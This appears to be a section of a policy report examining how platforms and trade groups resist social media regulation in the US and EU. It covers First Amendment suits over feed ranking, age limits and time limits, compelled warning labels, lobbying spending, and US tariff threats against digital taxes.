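Yang left mandates out of the comparison because companies, investors and advertisers would probably fight them. Companies have fought mandates, but they have also fought disclosure rules and taxes. In the United States they usually sue before a law takes effect, often through NetChoice. Its 41 members included Google, Meta, Netflix and X in 2025, according to The Star's *California limits on 'addictive' social media feeds for children largely upheld* (2025). In Europe companies more often wait for a regulator's decision and then challenge it. Since 2025 the US government has also threatened tariffs.

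### Whether a ranked feed is speech

Under the First Amendment, a US state cannot make a newspaper print a politician's reply, because choosing what to print is part of the paper's own speech. Platforms argue that ordering a feed is the same kind of choice.

The Supreme Court came close to settling whether ranking a feed is speech in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited platforms' freedom to remove or demote posts. The majority wrote that a platform is speaking when it builds a feed by its own standards, for instance by demoting posts that break its rules on hate speech. It left open whether this also holds for an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour, as engagement-based ranking largely does. EPIC, a privacy group that supports California's law, stresses this gap in *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive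 Feed Regulation*.

*Moody* also made such laws harder to attack. NetChoice had brought facial challenges, which ask a court to strike down a law for everyone. These succeed only if a law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its lawful ones, and the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not worked out everything the laws covered. In June 2026, five years after first blocking Florida's law, the judge called the law "literally impossible" to obey but still ordered a trial, Masnick and Gellis reported on the blog Techdirt.

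### California's feed law in court

California's SB 976, which bars personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents, became the main test of what *Moody* had left open. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court upheld most of the law, treating three of its rules differently from one another (Nelson (2025), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*).

On the feed restriction, the judges left open whether ranking is speech. They described a spectrum on which an algorithm that carries out human editorial instructions is probably expressive and one that only gives users what they appear to want probably is not. Where a platform falls depends on facts about its algorithm, and NetChoice had described the workings of only YouTube, Facebook and Instagram in any detail. The court therefore concluded that the trade group could not bring this claim for its members.

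The law also required platforms to hide like counts from minors by default. The court found this rule content-based because it bars platforms from telling minors one particular fact about a post. Content-based rules face strict scrutiny, which requires the state to use the least restrictive means of reaching its goal. The rule failed because California could have encouraged voluntary filters or taught families about them.

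The third rule makes minors' accounts private by default. Because it applies regardless of what the posts are about, the court reviewed it under intermediate scrutiny, a milder test, and found that it passed.

The reasoning on like counts gives firms a legal use for nudges and education. A platform can cite any voluntary tool it offers as evidence that the state could have relied on something gentler than a mandate. This is true even if hardly anyone uses the tool, unless the state can show that the tool doesn't work.

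After the ruling, the companies had to sue in their own names and explain their feeds. Meta, Google and TikTok did so on 13 November 2025. Meta (2025) argued that its "expressive choices" shape all its feeds, and it compared the law to one forcing museums and bookshops to drop their categories and arrange everything at random (MediaPost's *Tech Platforms Sue To Block California Law Restricting Recommendations*). TikTok argued that nobody could find the interesting videos without help among the more than 7 billion that Americans uploaded to it in 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*).

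In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block California's addictive-feeds law, writing that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He gave the example of a platform that shows cat videos because its algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, regardless of the board's opinion of cats. He contrasted this with deciding to ban posts about self-harm, which is a value judgment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

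The comparison with a mirror leaves out the company's choice of weights. When X cut the weight of a reply, a joke could overtake a question about an election although the user's interests had not changed. California could answer that a company picking weights to increase viewing time expresses no opinion on jokes or elections, much as a supermarket expresses none by putting sweets next to the till. The Ninth Circuit now has to decide how much human judgment must go into a ranking for it to count as a message. The companies asked it in September to block the law (MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026)), and California replied in October that the feeds are "habit-forming, addictive" and harmful to children (MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026)).

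If Davila's reasoning holds, a legislature can restrict the data behind a feed much more easily than it can dictate which posts appear. A ban on using a child's viewing history applies whatever the posts contain, while an order to demote hostile political posts depends on their content and so would probably face strict scrutiny. But demoting hostile posts is among the few ranking changes that reduced polarization in experiments. A platform could adopt that ranking voluntarily, and its feed would then be easier to defend as speech.

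### Time limits, age limits and vague bans

Courts have been less willing to allow a limit on total time. Virginia's one-hour default limit on social media for under-16s took effect on 1 January 2026, and a federal judge blocked it on 27 February (Kalau (2026), *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). In August a divided appeals court refused to let the state enforce it in the meantime (MediaPost (2026), *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits*). At a later hearing one judge saw a "big brother atmosphere" in the law (Law360, *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*).

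California's one-hour default limit still stands. It applies only to the personalised feed, so a teenager who reaches it can keep reading posts from friends, whereas Virginia's limit covers the whole app. This difference may matter legally, although different courts are deciding the two cases.

States have fared better in court with laws on who may have an account. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio, whose law requires parental consent for under-16s. Masnick and Gellis criticised the opinion for relying on one-sided stories of harm, and traced the trend to a 2025 Supreme Court decision that allowed age checks on pornography sites. In October the Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge to a similar law in Georgia (Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026)). It also let Florida enforce its restrictions on children's accounts (Law360's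 *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*).

| Law | What it regulates | Position in December 2026 | Delay from lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2021 | Which posts platforms may remove or demote | Trial pending | No final ruling after 5 years |
| Ohio | Parent's consent for under-16s' accounts | State won on appeal | About 29 months |
| Georgia | Parent's consent for under-16s' accounts | State won on appeal | About 15 months |
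| California SB 976, feeds | Personalised feeds for minors | In force, appeal pending | About 8 months |
| California SB 976, like counts | A number shown beside a post | Blocked | 23 months so far |
| Virginia | Total time on each app | Blocked, appeal pending | 9 months so far |

Even when a state wins in court, its rule can be delayed by one to two years. Rules that judges have treated as regulating content have faced the longest delays or lost in court. Six rules are too few to establish a pattern, and the delays also depend on which court hears the case.

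New cases are arriving faster than courts settle the old ones. In September 2026 California passed a stricter law, AB 1709, that bars addictive feeds, endless scrolling and autoplay for under-16s from 1 January 2027. Google, Meta and TikTok sued in early November in San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Jose, citing the First Amendment and Section 230 (Associated Press' *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children* (2026)). Filing in several courts gives them a chance of getting a judge who doesn't share Davila's view.

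New York's SAFE for Kids Act shows that lawsuits are only one source of delay. Its feed rules start on 25 January 2027, 31 months after the governor signed the Act, and the state spent most of that time writing them, finishing in July (BKReader's *NY Limits What Children Can See on Social Media*). NetChoice did not sue until November, when it also sued Vermont (Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*), and has asked a judge to block the New York rules before they start (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026)).

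Unlike California's precise rule about data, one Arkansas law is open-ended. It prohibits algorithms or design features that could "cause" a user to develop an eating disorder, buy drugs, die by suicide or become addicted (MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026)). A platform cannot know in advance which videos will have that effect on which user. The EU's duty to assess and reduce risk is nearly as open-ended, but a platform can satisfy the regulator by taking reasonable measures. A US court would probably strike down an open-ended ban more readily than a rule about viewing history, because a vague law can deter speech it doesn't cover.

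### Compulsory warnings and reports

Disclosure rules raise a different First Amendment question, because the state tells a company what to say. US courts allow governments to require companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, such as a list of ingredients. A mental health warning is easier to challenge, since researchers still disagree about how much social media harms the average teenager.

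NetChoice sued New York over its label law on 13 November 2026. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, objects to "state-scripted" messages that discourage people from using lawful services, and Mion (2026), in *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*, covers the same free speech claim. NetChoice also makes the "mouthpieces" argument against Minnesota's label, according to Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*. A judge has already blocked Colorado's label. At least three of the four state label laws described so far have ended up in court, even though labels leave the ranking formula alone.

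Legal challenges to disclosure rules have had mixed results. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with X against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, and the state later gave up that part of the law in a settlement. In August 2026 a federal judge threw out X's challenge to a New York law on disclosing content-moderation policies (Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law*). A judge blocked California's rule on publishing yearly figures about minor users, and the state did not appeal.

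The lawsuits have also led to some disclosure. Because courts now want facts about each algorithm, TikTok's complaint describes in what Rijo calls unusual detail how the company assembles its feeds, though TikTok chose which details to include.

### European courts

EU law does not normally suspend a duty while a company challenges it. To get a suspension, the company has to convince a judge that complying in the meantime would cause serious and irreparable harm.

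In 2023, after the European Commission put Amazon's shop on its list of very large platforms, Amazon asked the EU's General Court to suspend its duties to offer recommendations without profiling and to keep a public library of advertisements. The court's president suspended only the library duty, and a higher judge restored it about six months later, in March 2024. Amazon lost the main case in November 2025. The German fashion retailer Zalando had lost a similar case in September 2025.

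The large fall in sales in the Alibaba trial gives limited support to Amazon's case on recommendations, because Alibaba's customers could not refuse the change. Amazon's loss would depend on how many shoppers picked the option, and if few did, it would be hard to describe as irreparable harm.

Other challenges, such as the case over the supervision fee and X's appeal against its fine, have also changed little so far. In Europe the main delay comes from the Commission's investigations, which take years and precede any lawsuit.

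### The civil-liberties case against feed laws

Some opponents object on behalf of users, with arguments that would apply even if every platform were a nonprofit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed a brief against SB 976 with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. They argue that teenagers have free speech rights of their own, including a right to find what other people have written (Mackey, 2026, *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*).

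This argument holds whether or not an algorithm is expressive. If Davila is right that a feed only reflects the user's interests, then the feed is a tool for finding speech, like a library catalogue, and the state is restricting a reader's access to it. A 16-year-old who questions the family's religion would have to ask a parent's permission to receive recommendations about that religion, and the teenagers with the most to gain from strangers' posts may be the least able to ask.

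Speakers are harmed as well, because a feed limited to followed accounts doesn't show users anyone new. Small sellers lost most of their sales in the Alibaba trial, and an unknown writer or musician could face a similar loss of audience among minors.

Age checks also burden adults, because from 2027 SB 976 applies to every user whom the platform has not reasonably determined to be an adult. Advocacy groups point out that people can change a stolen password but not their face or date of birth (MediaPost's *Advocacy Groups Blast California Restrictions On Recommendations*). The Ninth Circuit did not rule on the age checks because the state had not yet written the rules for them. It added that users who object must bring their own case.

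Defenders of the law respond that posts remain available through search and through the accounts a teenager follows, that a parent can lift the restriction, and that some software can estimate age without asking for a document. The argument about availability is weaker for TikTok than for Instagram, since much of what people watch on TikTok comes from accounts they do not follow. The argument about age checks depends on how accurate the software is.

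Broad definitions can also catch services that lawmakers did not mean to regulate. Britain's Online Safety Act imposes its strictest duties partly on the basis of whether a service uses a "content recommender system". The Wikimedia Foundation sued because Wikipedia might face those duties, which include offering identity checks that could expose volunteer editors or weaken their control over articles. The High Court rejected the challenge in August 2025 but said its ruling did not give the government permission to impose rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia.

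EFF and others raised a harsher version of the objection when AB 1709 was before the legislature, arguing that its wording was broad enough to amount to a full ban for teenagers, according to Lecher (2026), in *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*. Meta makes a similar point about cutting teenagers off from family and friends. But EFF and Meta disagree on remedies. EFF has long supported strong privacy law for people of all ages, which would limit the personal data used in everyone's feed and cost Meta far more than a rule for minors.

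### Lobbying, and the rules that firms support

Disclosed lobbying budgets are large, but tiny relative to the companies' revenue. Meta reported spending about $24.4 million on federal lobbying in the United States in 2024, equal to 78 minutes of its revenue that year. In the EU, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated from the official lobbying register in 2025 that the digital industry spent €151 million a year, a third more than two years earlier. Meta spent the most, at €10 million.

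These sums cover every subject the companies lobby on, including competition, privacy and AI, so they can't show whether firms spend more against mandates than against taxes. The companies' stated positions are more useful for comparing opposition to the two, especially where a company supports a rule.

Meta supports making app stores check ages and obtain parents' consent before a child downloads an app. Utah passed the first such law in March 2025, and Meta, X and Snap welcomed it in a joint statement. Texas followed in May, although Apple's chief executive had lobbied the governor against the bill. These laws put the work and much of the legal risk on Apple and Google, and they do not regulate feeds. NetChoice, to which both Meta and Google belong, campaigns against such laws, so the industry splits when a rule shifts compliance costs and legal risk from one member to another.

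App-store age checks, which Meta supports, could still bring more of its users under feed rules. Until 2027, SB 976 applies only where a platform actually knows that a user is a minor, and an age signal from the phone would give Meta that knowledge. A government could therefore accept the companies' preferred age check and attach feed rules to it. The risk for regulators is that legislators will pass only the age check and consider the matter settled.

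Companies can also use voluntary settings to resist regulation. TikTok announced its 60-minute prompt for teenagers three weeks before its chief executive testified to Congress in March 2023. Instagram announced Teen Accounts on 17 September 2024, three days before California's governor signed SB 976. Companies plan such launches for months, so the timing does not prove a motive, but it gave both firms a new safety measure to cite. Google and TikTok also cited their parental controls and safety features when they sued over AB 1709.

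### Tariffs against taxes, and against the DSA

Foreign governments, unlike US states, face trade pressure from Washington. Canada had passed a 3% tax on the revenue that large digital companies earned from Canadian users, backdated to 2022. On 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due, President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Canada dropped it two days later, and the talks resumed.

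Canada's parliamentary budget officer had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about C$1.4 billion a year. That is less than 0.3% of the value of the goods Canada sells to the United States annually, so even a small chance of a broad tariff outweighed the revenue. Canada gained little from the concession, as the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35% on 1 August.

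Other governments also retreated that year. India ended its 6% levy on online advertising in April during trade negotiations with Washington, and New Zealand withdrew a digital tax bill in May. But Britain kept its 2% tax when it reached a trade deal with the United States the same month, and France kept its tax too.

US pressure has not made the EU withdraw the DSA. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. After the Commission fined X that December, the US trade representative's office threatened measures against European service companies, including Spotify and SAP. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the DSA, and four European campaigners from getting visas. In 2026 the Commission charged TikTok three times and Meta over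 addictive design. US pressure may have slowed or softened enforcement, and the X fine was small compared with the legal maximum, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

A tax may be easier to give up than a regulation. A finance minister can cancel it in a weekend, and a government can weigh the revenue it would lose against the exports it would lose by keeping the tax. Changing the DSA would require the European Parliament and the member states to agree on a new law.

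### Whether mandates meet the most resistance

The chance of a lawsuit alone does little to distinguish the types of regulation. Companies or their trade groups have challenged both California feed laws, the New York and Virginia laws, most of the warning labels, and all four US taxes on platforms and digital ads.

| Tool | Usual grounds | Results so far | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed and time mandates, US states | Free speech, Section 230 | Mixed | 8 months to 2 years |
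| Non-profiled option, EU | Harm to business | Amazon lost | None |
| Compulsory warnings and reports, US states | Compelled speech | Mixed | A year or more where blocked |
| State and city taxes, US | Federal limits on online taxes, free speech | Maryland's tax struck down, others pending | None while in force, but refunds if the state loses |
| Digital taxes abroad | Trade discrimination | Canada, India and New Zealand gave way | Permanent |
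| Voluntary nudges | – | No lawsuits | – |

Voluntary nudges attract the least open resistance, but firms choose these tools themselves and can reject stronger ones before the public hears of them, as Instagram did with default break reminders. When a legislature requires a nudge, companies treat it like any other mandate. NetChoice sued over Virginia's time limit even though it was a default that parents could change.

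It is less certain that mandates provoke uniquely strong resistance. They face the most lawsuits in the United States partly because so many states have passed them. Taxes abroad have had the worst outcomes, since three governments abandoned them without a court ruling. This record is consistent with Yang's scores, in which companies and investors opposed taxes as strongly as the scale allowed.

Cost only partly explains which rules firms fight. Meta went to court over the EU's tiny supervision fee. Yet in August 2026 it agreed, in a settlement with US states, to pay up to $18 billion and strengthen protections for teenagers, including many safeguards that the industry is contesting in state laws (Law360's *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act*). Three months later it sued over AB 1709. A settlement binds only the company that signs it and leaves open whether ranking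 is speech, while a court defeat on that question would affect every later feed law.
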